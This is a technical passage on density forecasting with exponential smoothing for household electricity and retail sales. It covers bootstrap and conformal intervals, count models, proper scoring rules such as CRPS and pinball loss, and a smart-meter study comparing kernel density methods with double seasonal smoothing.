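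For some models, simulation is the only practical method. According to the release notes for CRAN's *smooth v4.5.2* (2026), an R package for exponential smoothing, models with multiplicative errors have no usable closed form for the covariances between horizons. The package's analytical option now sets those covariances to zero, so summing the covariance matrix to get the variance of a weekly total treats the days as independent. The options based on simulated or empirical errors don't have this problem.

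The bootstrap draws future errors from the residuals, the model's past one-step errors, instead of from a normal distribution. It draws with replacement, so the same residual can come up again. The textbook section *3.5 Prediction intervals* describes the steps. In the first worked example, SES with a = 0.2 ended on a level of 21 kWh after errors of +5, −5, +10, 0 and −5. If the program draws +10 from these five, use on day 6 is 31 kWh and the level rises to 23. If it then draws −5, use on day 7 is 18 kWh and the level falls to 22.

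The bootstrap preserves any skew in the errors and needs almost no extra computation, but the forecaster has to assume that future errors will resemble past ones and that their order doesn't matter. If high errors tend to follow high errors, drawing them one by one destroys the pattern, so the forecaster should draw blocks of consecutive errors instead. With only 100 residuals, the 99% quantile for tomorrow depends on the largest one or two, and no simulated error can exceed the largest in the record. The method can also simulate negative consumption, for example by applying an error of −15 kWh from a cold month with a level of 40 to a mild month with a level of 10.

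### Errors measured at each horizon

Residuals also understate the errors on new data, because the software chose the parameters to make the residuals small. A forecaster can avoid this by measuring errors on days that were not used to fit the model. She fits the model to days 1 to 200, forecasts days 201 to 207 and records the seven errors. Then she moves the window forward by one day and repeats until the data run out. This gives a separate collection of errors for each horizon from one to seven days. If the 10% and 90% quantiles of the seven-day errors are −5 and +9 kWh, a seven-day-ahead point forecast of 20 kWh becomes an 80% interval from 15 to 29 kWh.

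These intervals need neither a normal distribution nor a variance formula. They also include the effects of badly estimated parameters and a wrong model, because both influenced the recorded errors. For a weekly total, the forecaster can record the errors of past weekly totals in the same way. The method needs a long history, since one year contains only 52 separate weeks. Overlapping windows supply more errors, but neighbouring windows are nearly identical. The quantiles can also vary erratically from day to day, so the interval for day 7 may be narrower than the one for day 6.

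Earlier researchers looked for methods that need less data. Gardner built intervals from the standard deviation of the fitted errors at each horizon, using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. A 95% interval then extends 4.5 standard deviations on either side, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. Coverage on data from the first M competition (M1) was very close to the target, which shows how much the fitted errors understated the actual forecast errors. Chatfield objected that such intervals are sometimes too wide to be useful. Taylor and Bunn instead fitted quantiles of the errors as a smooth function of the horizon, guided by the theoretical variance formulas. Gardner describes their results on simulated and M1 data as excellent.

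Conformal prediction uses held-out errors to build intervals with a coverage guarantee. The forecaster keeps a stretch of data out of fitting, called the calibration set, and sorts the absolute forecast errors on it for the chosen horizon. With 99 errors, the 80th smallest is the half-width of an 80% interval. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the interval has at least an 80% chance of containing the outcome, regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model. *Probabilistic Forecasting*, the guide to the small Python package peshbeen, describes conformal prediction and three ways of resampling calibration errors.

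Consumption data often violate the condition about ranking. Errors from a mild autumn are a poor guide to errors in a cold January, so an interval that covers 80 percent of days over a year may cover a much smaller share in the month when the network is under most strain. An interval based on absolute errors is also symmetric, and it does not give a full distribution. Forecasters can address both problems by using signed errors and repeating the calculation for many quantiles, but quantiles further into the tail need more calibration data.

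### Keeping forecasts above zero

Modelling the logarithm of consumption rules out negative values. The forecaster takes the logarithm of each past value, applies SES and the variance formula to the transformed series, and exponentiates the resulting quantiles. The forecast distribution is always positive and right-skewed, as in the log-normal row of the table above.

When a forecast is converted from the log scale to kWh, the middle of the distribution becomes the median, and the mean is higher. In the table the median is 3.9 kWh and the mean is 5. Adding up seven converted point forecasts therefore gives a weekly total that is too low. The distribution of a total has no simple formula, so the forecaster has to simulate it. At long horizons, a variance that grows steadily on the log scale makes the upper quantiles in kWh grow very fast. The method also cannot handle zeros, because zero has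 no logarithm. This hardly matters for the Erbil homes, where zeros are very rare, but for slow-moving products the forecaster has to model the zeros separately. Gardner mentions a model by Snyder that does this, using logarithms for the days with sales and a constant probability that a sale occurs.

A cruder method is truncation, in which the forecaster keeps the normal distribution, removes the part below zero and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example this raises the mean from 5 to 5.8 kWh, so the density forecast no longer agrees with the point forecast it came from. She could instead move the 11 percent of probability that lies below zero to exactly zero. This raises the mean only to 5.2 kWh, but the forecast then gives an 11 percent chance that the home will use nothing all day, which would be absurd for most homes but quite plausible for a product.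 In a simulation, the program should cut off negative values only after it has finished each path. If it feeds the cut-off values back into the level, the level drifts upwards, because the program removes low errors and keeps high ones. Neither version makes the upper tail much longer, and an upper tail that is too short is often a more serious fault than negative values.

Multiplicative errors address a different problem, namely that busy periods are usually more variable than quiet ones. The model becomes

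y(t) = level(t−1) × (1 + e(t))

level(t) = level(t−1) × (1 + a·e(t))

where e(t) is now a relative error. If its standard deviation is 20 percent, use varies by 4 kWh at a level of 20 and by 8 kWh at a level of 40. With a seasonal component, the spread follows the season as well. In Erbil, such a model would make the January intervals about 60 percent wider than those for July.

Multiplicative errors alone do not keep forecasts positive. If the relative errors are normal with a standard deviation of 80 percent, as with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, the probability of negative use is still 11 percent. The forecaster also has to choose an error distribution that cannot go below −100 percent, such as a shifted log-normal. For a series with a steady level, switching to multiplicative errors may change little. Gardner describes an experiment in which Snyder and co-authors generated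 sales with multiplicative errors and no trend or season, then fitted SES with additive and with multiplicative errors. The recommended stock levels differed very little between the two versions, except when the series contained a major jump.

### Count distributions

For a product that sells a few units a day, the forecast should assign probabilities to sales of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The Poisson distribution is the simplest choice for counts, but its variance equals its mean, and sales usually vary more than that. The negative binomial distribution has a second parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean.

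*A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (De Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) combined it with exponential smoothing for a Walmart sales forecasting competition, which a later section covers. The model treats each day's sales as a draw from a negative binomial distribution. The mean is a smoothed level multiplied by a calendar factor for the day, and the variance-to-mean ratio is fixed. After each day, the model updates the level as in SES, using actual sales divided by the calendar factor. A grid search over the smoothing parameter, the variance-to-mean ratio and the level selects the combination that makes the past sales most probable.

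That gives a distribution for tomorrow only. For later days, the program simulates paths. Each day it draws a non-negative whole number of sales and uses it to update the smoothed level before the next draw.

The team calculated the calendar factors from the total sales of each department in each store and applied them to all the department's products, because one product in one store sells too little to show its own weekly pattern. The factors cover the day of the week, the month, events such as Easter, and the days when each state pays out food assistance. They set all this up by hand and acknowledge that adapting it to another retailer would need expert work. They also report that the distribution suits high-level totals less well, because the ratio of variance to mean is small there. To forecast a product's total sales across several stores, they added up the stores' simulated paths as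 if they were independent. Sales would not be independent if a hot weekend raised ice cream sales everywhere, and the intervals for the total would then be too narrow, as they are when a forecaster ignores the covariance between days.

A distribution with two parameters also cannot take every shape. The product in the earlier example sells nothing on six days out of ten, one unit on two days and two units on the other two. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts 23 percent of the probability below zero. The matching negative binomial gives 56 percent to zero sales, 31 percent to one unit and 10 percent to two. It is close on zeros, but its probability of selling two units is half the actual one, perhaps because customers buy this product in pairs. Models that treat the occurrence of a sale and its size separately can capture such patterns, but they have more parameters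 to estimate from very few sales.

Forecasters have long used Croston's method, from 1972, for intermittent series. It smooths the size of each sale and the gap between sales separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed gap. It is a poor basis for a density forecast. Gardner reports that Shenstone and Hyndman found no statistical model behind it that matches the properties of intermittent data, so the published formulas for its variance are only approximations.

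### What the formulas leave out

The variance formulas take a, s and the current level as known. In practice the software estimates them, and its estimate of s is too small if it is based on the plain average of the squared residuals. The five squared errors in the first worked example add up to 175. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 5.9 kWh. If the software had estimated the smoothing parameter and the starting level from the same five days, it would need to divide by three instead, which gives 7.6 kWh. With a hundred observations, this correction raises the standard deviation by about 1 percent.

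Errors in a matter more for totals than for single days. If the true value is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.3, the table above shows that the standard deviation is about 20 percent too high for day 7 and more than 50 percent too high for the weekly total. *Pure Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models* warns that estimates from short series are often unnecessarily large, and finds that shrinking them towards zero improves both the point forecasts and the intervals. Snyder, Ord and Koehler, in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, propose methods that widen the intervals to allow for estimation error, for a class of models that includes SES. A forecaster can also generate artificial series from the fitted model, refit the model to each one, and simulate the future from every refitted version. That takes hundreds of fits per series, which is a lot of computation for a retailer with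 millions of products.

How much coverage is at stake? The blog post Modern Forecasting's *How confident are you?* describes a simulation of 1,000 monthly series with a level and an additive season. The models used 96 months for fitting and forecast the next 24 with 95% intervals. The table gives width and interval score (lower is better) relative to the correct model with estimated parameters:

| Model | Coverage | Relative width | Relative interval score |
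|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, true parameters | 95.1% | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Correct, estimated parameters | 93.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With an unnecessary trend | 91.0% | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Without the season | 95.8% | 2.25 | 2.09 |

Estimating the parameters lowered coverage by 1.3 points and worsened the score by 4 percent. Including an unnecessary trend did more harm. The model without a seasonal component had good coverage, but only because it treated the seasonal pattern as noise, which made its intervals more than twice as wide.

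Coverage is lower on real data, as the M1 and M3 series showed. In *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a blog post on R-bloggers, Hyndman reports that nominal 95% intervals from ETS models had 71 to 87 percent coverage in his 2002 tests. Parameter estimation reduced coverage so little in the simulation that most of this shortfall probably comes from wrong models and changes in the series. Formulas for parameter uncertainty would not correct for these problems, but measuring errors at each horizon on new data would partly correct for them.

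### Smoothing the distribution itself

All the methods so far forecast a level and then put a distribution around it. Another approach applies exponential smoothing to the distribution directly. For any threshold, say 20 kWh, each day gets a 1 if use was at or below it and a 0 if use was above it. Smoothing this series estimates the probability that use will be at or below 20 kWh, and doing the same for every threshold gives a complete distribution. In this distribution, each past value is a possible future value, with its smoothing weight as its probability.

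For the five days of the first worked example, with a = 0.2, leaving out the starting level and rescaling the weights so that they add up to one gives this distribution:

| Daily use (kWh) | 16 | 17 | 22 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% | 30% | 24% | 12% | 19% |
| Probability of this value or less | 15% | 45% | 69% | 81% | 100% |

The median is 22 kWh and the 80% quantile is 25. Gardner explains that this is equivalent to Taylor's exponentially weighted quantile regression, which fits each quantile directly and gives recent days more weight. It needs no assumption about the distribution's shape and can handle skew, zeros and two peaks. It can forecast negative use only if the data contain some.

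The drawback is that it relies on few observations. With a = 0.2, the weights carry about as much information as nine equally weighted days, however long the series, and that is too few to estimate a 95% quantile well. Lowering a helps with the tails but makes the distribution slower to follow a change in level. The distribution is also the same for every horizon, whereas the spread in the SES model grows with the horizon. Taylor tested the method on 256 series of daily supermarket sales, after removing the seasonal pattern. He combined the quantiles into point forecasts, and the best combinations beat several standard smoothing methods and the supermarket company's own method. This is good evidence that the quantiles contain useful information, but it isn't a test of the density forecasts.

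*Wasserstein Exponential Smoothing for Distributional Time Series Forecasting*, by Matsubara and colleagues (2026), averages distributions in a different way. The data for each day are themselves a distribution, such as the 48 half-hourly readings from one meter. The forecast for tomorrow is also a distribution, and after each day the method updates every quantile q separately:

new forecast quantile(q) = (1 − a) × old forecast quantile(q) + a × observed quantile(q)

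The name comes from the Wasserstein distance, which in this version is the square root of the average squared difference between the quantiles of two distributions. The update moves the forecast a fraction a of the way to the new observation along the shortest path under this distance.

Smoothing quantiles can give a different result from smoothing probabilities. For example, the old forecast might be a narrow distribution around 10 and the new observation a narrow distribution around 20, with a = 0.5. Averaging the probabilities then gives two peaks, at 10 and at 20, which makes more sense if the household switches between two habits. Averaging the quantiles gives one narrow peak at 15, which makes more sense if the whole distribution has shifted.

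Matsubara and colleagues tested the method on ten London households, each with between 524 and 816 complete days of half-hourly readings. They first removed the regular pattern by subtracting the average for each half-hour of each weekday, calculated from the first 120 days. Each day's 48 remainders formed that day's distribution. They forecast one day ahead over the last 30 percent of each series and compared the method with four more complex methods, which use autoregression or regression to relate each day's distribution to earlier distributions.

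Wasserstein smoothing had the lowest average distance for all ten households. Its error was 1 to 13 percent below that of the best rival method for each household, and about 6 percent below on average. For five households, however, its advantage over one of the four rivals, an autoregressive method, was not statistically significant.

The design may have favoured the smoothing method, which follows slow changes well. The weekday averages came from the first 120 days only, so any later change between summer and winter stayed in the data. The comparison also lacked simple references. Two obvious ones are yesterday's distribution, which is the same method with a = 1, and the average of all past days.

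Unlike the other forecasts in this section, this one describes how tomorrow's half-hourly readings will be distributed within the day. It does not describe when the high readings will occur or how uncertain tomorrow's total is. Giving the method one total per day would not make it describe that uncertainty, because the observed distribution would then be a single point. Each update would shrink the spread of the forecast by the factor 1 − a, and after a few weeks only the point forecast of SES would be left.

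## Scoring a density forecast against the benchmark

Consumption takes only one value on any day, so researchers cannot tell from a single day whether a density forecast had the right probabilities. They have to judge many forecasts together.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside its 80% intervals, about 10% below them and about 10% above. Coverage, the share that falls inside, is not a full test of calibration, because intervals that are wide but too high can also contain 80% of outcomes, with nearly all the rest falling below them.

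Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are. It is worthless by itself because it depends only on the forecasts, and anyone can forecast 19.9 to 20.1 kWh every day. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that calibration is not enough either. They simulated 10,000 rounds in which the outcome varied around a centre that itself changed at random. The ideal forecaster knew the centre and gave the correct distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignored the centre and always gave the long-run distribution. Two others knew the centre but distorted the forecast.

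| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Random bias or excess spread | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Correct distribution mixed with a shifted copy | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

Coverage is nearly the same for all four. For a household, the climatological forecast would be the same distribution all year.

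Gneiting and his co-authors recommend the sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated. Comparing intervals by coverage and average width can still favor the wrong forecast. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives an example with a simulated series whose variability changes over time. The correct 95% intervals had an average width of 4.00. A rival set had the same coverage and an average width of 3.79, but its intervals shrank to a single point when the series was most uncertain. The interval score, which M4 also used and for which lower is better, was 9.55 for the correct intervals and 10.64 for the rival set.

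Coverage also depends on which forecasts a researcher pools. If 80% intervals cover 90% of outcomes one day ahead and 70% seven days ahead, the pooled coverage can be exactly 80%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) therefore measures calibration separately at each horizon. Separate measurement is also useful for exponential smoothing, because a wrong smoothing parameter makes the intervals widen too fast or too slowly.

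### Pinball loss and CRPS

The pinball loss scores a single quantile forecast. If q is the forecast of the quantile with probability p, and y is the outcome, then

loss = p·(y − q) if y is above q

loss = (1 − p)·(q − y) if y is at or below q

Suppose the forecast 90% quantile is 26 kWh. If the home uses 30 kWh, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If it uses 22 kWh, the loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The true quantile minimises the expected loss because raising q slightly reduces the loss at rate p on days when use is above q and increases it at rate 1 − p on the other days. These effects balance when the share of days below q is p. The M4 score for a 95% interval, before scaling, is 40 times the sum of the pinball losses of its two limits.

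The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. If F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome of x or less,

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) is 0 for values below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. The formula takes every threshold x, compares the forecast probability of "x or less" with what happened, and adds up the squared differences.

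When sales are in whole units, the integral is a sum. Suppose the product sells nothing with probability 0.6, one unit with probability 0.2 and two units with probability 0.2. F is then 0.6 between zero and one, and 0.8 between one and two. If the product sells one unit, the CRPS is 0.6² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.40. It is 0.20 if nothing sells and 1.00 if two units sell, so the average is 0.40 if the probabilities are right. The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so forecasting zero every day would average 0.60. The density forecast's average is a third lower.

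The CRPS also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles. Researchers usually approximate it with a grid of evenly spaced quantiles, and *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) notes that the quantile score converges to the CRPS as the grid becomes finer. Some leave out the factor of two, as Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) do in *Foundation or Formula*. This halves every score but does not change the ratio between two methods' scores.

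For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form. With z = (y − m)/s,

CRPS = s·[z·(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. Take a forecast with mean 20 and standard deviation 4 kWh. If the home uses 26 kWh, z is 1.5 and the score is 4 × (1.300 + 0.259 − 0.564) = 3.98. If it uses exactly 20 kWh, the score is 4 × (0.7979 − 0.5642) = 0.93.

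The score isn't zero in the second case because the forecast also gave probability to other values. Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, show that any CRPS can be split into two parts. The first is the score the forecast would get if the outcome fell at its median, which measures spread. The rest measures how far the outcome lay from the centre. Spread accounts for 0.93 of the 3.98 above.

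### Why a score has to be proper

A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the distribution she believes in. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. The table shows this for a home whose use really has a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 4 kWh:

| Forecast mean and standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Change | Mean absolute error of the median | Coverage of 80% interval |
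|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 4 (correct) | 2.26 | – | 3.19 | 80% |
| 20 and 2 | 2.44 | +8% | 3.19 | 48% |
| 20 and 6 | 2.37 | +5% | 3.19 | 95% |
| 20 and 8 | 2.62 | +16% | 3.19 | 99% |
| 22 and 4 | 2.54 | +12% | 3.58 | 75% |

Improper scores can lead to absurd conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure, each based on five runs of a weather model, and multiplied the spread of the runs by different factors to see which scored best. The runs were too close together, with typical errors 1.55 times their typical spread. The CRPS was best at a factor of 1.62. The "linear score", which is the forecast density at the outcome, was best at 0.05, which would make the forecasts so narrow that most outcomes would fall outside them.

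Two proper scores can also rank imperfect methods differently, because propriety guarantees only that the true distribution scores best on average. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the density at the outcome, was best at 2.41 because it very harshly penalizes outcomes that the forecast treated as nearly impossible.

The table also shows that the CRPS penalizes a wrong spread only mildly. Halving the standard deviation cuts coverage from 80 to 48 percent but raises the CRPS by just 8 percent. A method with a CRPS a few percent lower than that of exponential smoothing may therefore have much better intervals, so coverage should be reported alongside the score.

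### Comparing scores across series

Because the CRPS is in the units of the data, series with large values dominate a plain average. The usual remedy is the scaling used in M4, which divides each series' score by the error of a naive or seasonal naive forecast on its past data. Neupane does this for each home, using data from before the test period. The forecaster cannot influence the divisor, so the scaled score stays proper.

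The divisor is only an estimate, however. In simulated monthly series with a yearly cycle, Ebrahim and colleagues found that its standard deviation was a third of its mean with 24 months of history and 9 percent with 200 months. Ratios between two methods' scores are affected much less, because both scores have the same divisor. A calm test period can also make every method look good. If a product never sold in the past, the divisor is zero and the scaled score is undefined.

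Scaling can reverse a ranking, as in this invented case with two homes:

| | Past naive error (kWh) | CRPS of method X | CRPS of method Y | Scaled X | Scaled Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small home | 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Large home | 10 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average | | 3.50 | 3.45 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Method Y scores better in kWh, and method X scores better after scaling. In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) attribute this to the CRPS growing in proportion to the scale of the data, which gives the most uncertain observations the most weight. The same happens within one series if winter use is more variable than summer use. Bolin and Wallin propose a version of the CRPS that corrects for the forecast's own spread and remains proper, but they point out that the extra weight is sometimes appropriate.

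The right weights for averaging scores depend on the user. A network operator has to supply every kWh, so large homes should count more. A researcher who wants to know which method will probably suit the next home should weight homes equally. For this reason, *TMAML* (2026), which covers series with little history, averages the scores of individual series instead of pooling them into one ratio. Retailers may prefer to weight by sales value, as the M5 competition did for Walmart.

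### Skill and the share of the improvement

Written as a formula, the skill of a method with score S relative to a reference is

skill = 1 − S/S_ref

Its size depends heavily on the reference. Suppose four methods have these average CRPS values on the same data:

| Method | CRPS | Skill over naive | Skill over seasonal naive | Skill over ETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 7.6 | 0% | −52% | −90% |
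| Seasonal naive | 5.0 | 34% | 0% | −25% |
| ETS | 4.0 | 47% | 20% | 0% |
| New method | 3.8 | 50% | 24% | 5% |

A report that the new method halves the CRPS of the naive forecast would be true, but a user who already runs ETS would reduce CRPS by only 5 percent by switching.

A second measure expresses how much of the available improvement ETS already provides:

share = (S_seasonal naive − S_ETS) / (S_seasonal naive − S_best)

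Here the share is (5.0 − 4.0)/(5.0 − 3.8), or 83 percent. Gneiting and Raftery describe a general skill score of the same form, but with a hypothetical perfect forecast in place of the best tested method. Nobody can forecast a household's use perfectly, so the best tested method is a more realistic standard.

The share depends on how good the seasonal naive forecast is. If the researcher had chosen that forecast's intervals badly, so that it scored 7.0 instead of 5.0, the share would rise to 94 percent even though ETS and the new method were unchanged. The share is also unstable when the best method barely beats the seasonal naive forecast. In addition, the best method ranks first partly by luck, and a better one may appear next year. The share is therefore most informative alongside the skill over ETS, which does not depend on the seasonal naive forecast.

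Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Murphy showed earlier that, for forecasts of yes-or-no events, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Researchers can avoid the problem by ranking methods on their average scores and using skill scores only to describe the gaps between them.

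### A better centre or a better spread

Comparing the CRPS with a point score can suggest where a gain comes from. In the earlier table of normal forecasts, a wrong spread raises the CRPS but leaves the absolute error unchanged, while a wrong centre raises both by 12 percent. If a new method beats ETS by 10 percent on the CRPS but only 1 percent on absolute error, most of its advantage probably comes from the spread or shape of its distributions. In Neupane's study, the naive and seasonal naive forecasts had almost equal point errors over the first week, but the naive forecast's density score was 17 percent worse because its intervals were far too wide.

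Equal gains on both scores are harder to interpret. Suppose temperature data reduce the standard deviation of the errors for a home from 4 to 3 kWh. If the new forecast also uses a standard deviation of 3, both scores fall by 25 percent. If it still uses 4, the absolute error falls by 25 percent and the CRPS by 23 percent. That two-point difference could easily be noise, but the 80% intervals would cover 91 percent of outcomes, so coverage is a better check on the spread in this case.

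The comparison also assumes that the point forecast is the median. On skewed data, a method that reports the mean will have a higher absolute error, which a reader could mistake for a less accurately centred distribution. How a study averages its scores can also matter. Neupane summarises relative point errors with a geometric mean and density scores with a ratio of arithmetic means, so small differences between the two summaries may come from the averaging.

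### Paired tests

One method may have a lower average score by chance. Both methods forecast the same series on the same days, so a test should use the differences between their scores. Difficult days usually raise both scores, and taking the differences removes much of this shared effect.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a common choice for comparing two methods across many series. The researcher takes one score difference per series, ranks the differences by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks separately for the series each method wins. If neither method is better, the two sums should be similar. Neupane applies the test to 38 homes, not to the 54,720 individual forecasts, because forecasts for one home are not independent. Treating the 38 homes as independent probably still overstates the evidence, since homes in the same city share their weather.

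The Wilcoxon test reflects performance on typical series, so its result can contradict the average score. A method might score slightly better in 30 homes but much worse in eight, and so have the worse average. Ebrahim and colleagues mention this possibility for skewed errors, such as those of intermittent series.

With 23 comparisons at the 5 percent level, about one will look significant even if all the methods are equally good. Neupane corrects for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. He also uses the Nemenyi test, which compares average ranks. With 24 methods and 38 homes, the gap between two methods' average ranks must be at least 5.90 to be significant, so this test misses many real differences. Ebrahim and colleagues instead limit the expected share of false findings among claimed differences to 5 percent.

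For a single long series, such as the total load of a grid, researchers often use the Diebold-Mariano test. It divides the average difference between two methods' scores by a standard error that allows for correlation over time. Suppose one method is better by 0.2 kWh a day on average over 400 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 2 kWh. If the days were independent, the standard error would be 0.1 and the ratio 2.0, just enough for significance at the 5 percent level. If the correlation between two days' differences is 0.5 for consecutive days and halves with each additional day between them, the standard error is 0.17 and the ratio only 1.2. Forecasts for overlapping periods often have correlated errors.

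### The untested tails

Many studies score only the nine quantiles from 10 to 90 percent, partly because pre-trained models often produce no others. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) describes these nine as the typical training grid and warns that reliable extreme quantiles generally require retraining.

For a correct normal forecast, Neupane's nine-quantile formula overstates the CRPS by about 9 percent, although he writes that nine quantiles slightly understate it. The formula overstates the CRPS because the expected pinball loss is largest near the median and the grid omits the small losses in the tails. This approximation error hardly affects skill, since it is similar for most methods.

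The more serious problem is that nothing beyond the outer quantiles affects the score. In the earlier example with a mean of 5 kWh, the normal and log-normal distributions had almost the same 90% quantile, but their 99% quantiles differed by about 6 kWh. A network operator who must avoid overloads needs to know which is right, and the nine quantiles do not test this. Even in the full CRPS, quantiles outside the 10% to 90% range contribute only about 7% of the expected value for a correct normal forecast. Forecasters who care about extremes should report the pinball loss and the observed frequency at the tail quantiles separately.

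*$t_0$* (2026), which presents a pre-trained model of the same name, shows how large the hidden error can be. When a user requested a more extreme quantile than the model produced, the software returned the outermost one it had. As a result, about 10% of outcomes fell below the supposed 1% quantile. Adding exponential tails reduced the scaled loss at the 99% quantile from 0.164 to 0.088 without changing the quantiles between 10% and 90%. Readers may also need to check what a study means by "tail", since the tail test in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the 10% and 90% quantiles.

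Extreme quantiles are hard to test. In a year of daily readings, only three or four should exceed a correct 99% quantile. Researchers can pool many homes to get more cases, but one cold spell may push dozens of homes above their quantiles on the same day, so the cases are not independent.

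## Kernel density methods against exponential smoothing on 1,000 Irish smart meters

Smart meters let researchers forecast a single customer's electricity use for each half-hour. Arora and Taylor, who published their study in *Omega* in March 2016, knew of no earlier density forecasts for individual meters. They compared seven kernel methods, which build a distribution from a customer's own past readings, with double seasonal exponential smoothing (HWT), which Taylor had introduced in 2003.

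### The meters and the test month

The readings come from an Irish trial of tariffs that charge more at busy times of day. According to Irish Environment, the trial recorded normal use from July to December 2009, then tested the tariffs and new kinds of feedback from January to December 2010. Arora and Taylor used half-hourly readings from 800 homes and 200 small and medium-sized businesses between 2 January and 31 August 2010. All of these readings are from the test year, when 580 of the 800 homes were on the new tariffs.

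The researchers fitted each method to the first seven months of data (10,128 readings per customer) and tested it on August (1,488 readings per customer). From each midnight in August, every method forecast each half-hour up to a week ahead. No method used weather data, because the researchers did not want to assume that affordable weather forecasts exist near every meter.

They divided each customer's readings by that customer's highest reading, so that all values lay between 0 and 1, and then averaged the CRPS over customers. This prevents large users from dominating the average, but it gives little weight to a home with one extreme peak, because nearly all its other values become small.

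Public holidays needed special treatment because many businesses close. In the fitting period, the researchers replaced holiday readings with those of a recent working day. They forecast the one August holiday as either a working day or a Sunday, whichever the customer's use on the June holiday had resembled more.

### Double seasonal smoothing

HWT tracks a level, a correction for each of the 48 half-hours of the day, and a further correction for each of the 336 half-hours of the week. Taylor (2010), in *Exponentially Weighted Methods for Forecasting Intraday Time Series with Multiple Seasonal Cycles*, sets out the equations. The first gives the deviation of actual use from its seasonal value:

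e(t) = y(t) − [level(t−1) + day(t−48) + week(t−336)]

Each of the three components then absorbs a share of this deviation:

level(t) = level(t−1) + a·e(t)

day(t) = day(t−48) + b·e(t)

week(t) = week(t−336) + c·e(t)

At 19:00 on a Wednesday, day(t−48) is the correction for 19:00 as it stood on Tuesday, and week(t−336) is the extra correction for Wednesdays at 19:00 as it stood a week ago. These lags are worth checking when programming the method, because *Hierarchical Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity Demand with Smart Meter Data* (Ben Taieb, Taylor and Hyndman, 2020) and *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (Haben, Giasemidis and colleagues, 2018) both print the last two updates with a lag of one period. With that lag, the corrections would no longer follow a cycle.

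Neighbouring deviations tend to be alike, since an oven that is on now is often still on half an hour later. The model therefore carries a share r of the last deviation forward:

y(t) = level(t−1) + day(t−48) + week(t−336) + r·e(t−1) + u(t)

Here u(t) is a new random error, normally distributed with constant standard deviation. Taylor found that this residual correction substantially improves accuracy and treats it as an integral part of the method.

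For the Irish homes, the average parameter values were a = 0.009, b = 0.019, c = 0.12 and r = 0.42. Suppose a home has a level of 0.50 kWh per half-hour, a correction of +0.40 for 19:00 and a further −0.10 for Wednesdays at 19:00, so its seasonal value is 0.80 kWh. If use in the previous half-hour was 0.30 kWh above the seasonal value for that half-hour, the forecast is 0.80 + 0.42 × 0.30 = 0.93 kWh. The home then uses 1.30 kWh, which is 0.50 above its seasonal value. The level rises to 0.5045, the 19:00 correction to 0.4095 and the Wednesday correction to −0.04.

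Because the level updates 48 times a day, even a smoothing parameter as small as 0.009 would let it cover about 35 percent of a permanent shift in a home's use within a day. With the businesses' average value of 0.014, it would cover about 49 percent. The residual correction fades much sooner. After an hour, 18 percent of a deviation remains in the forecast for homes and 35 percent for businesses, whose average r was 0.592. After three hours, hardly any remains.

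To get a density, Arora and Taylor simulated 10,000 paths from each midnight, with a fresh normal error for every half-hour.

Taylor and Snyder (2012), in *Forecasting intraday time series with multiple seasonal cycles*, find it unappealing that HWT uses the same daily cycle for every day of the week and has so many terms to initialise and update (385 for half-hourly data). Taylor defends the shared daily cycle as capturing what the days have in common, with the weekly corrections accounting for their differences. He also found that he could start all the seasonal terms at zero without losing accuracy on a series of calls to a British health helpline.

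### Kernel densities

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each past reading and adds the bumps up:

density(y) = sum over past readings i of weight(i) × K(y − y(i))

The weights add up to one. K is the kernel, in this study a normal curve, and the bandwidth sets its width. A wide kernel blurs real features such as a second peak, and a narrow one leaves the density jagged. The method assumes no particular shape for the density, so it can reproduce the skew and double peaks that are common in household data.

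The seven methods differ in the weights they give to the past six months of readings:

| Method | Past readings that count |
|---|---|
| KD-U | All of them, equally |
| KD-W | The same half-hour of the week |
| KD-IC | The same half-hour of the day, on the same type of day (weekday or weekend) |
| CKD-W | All, weighted by closeness in the week |
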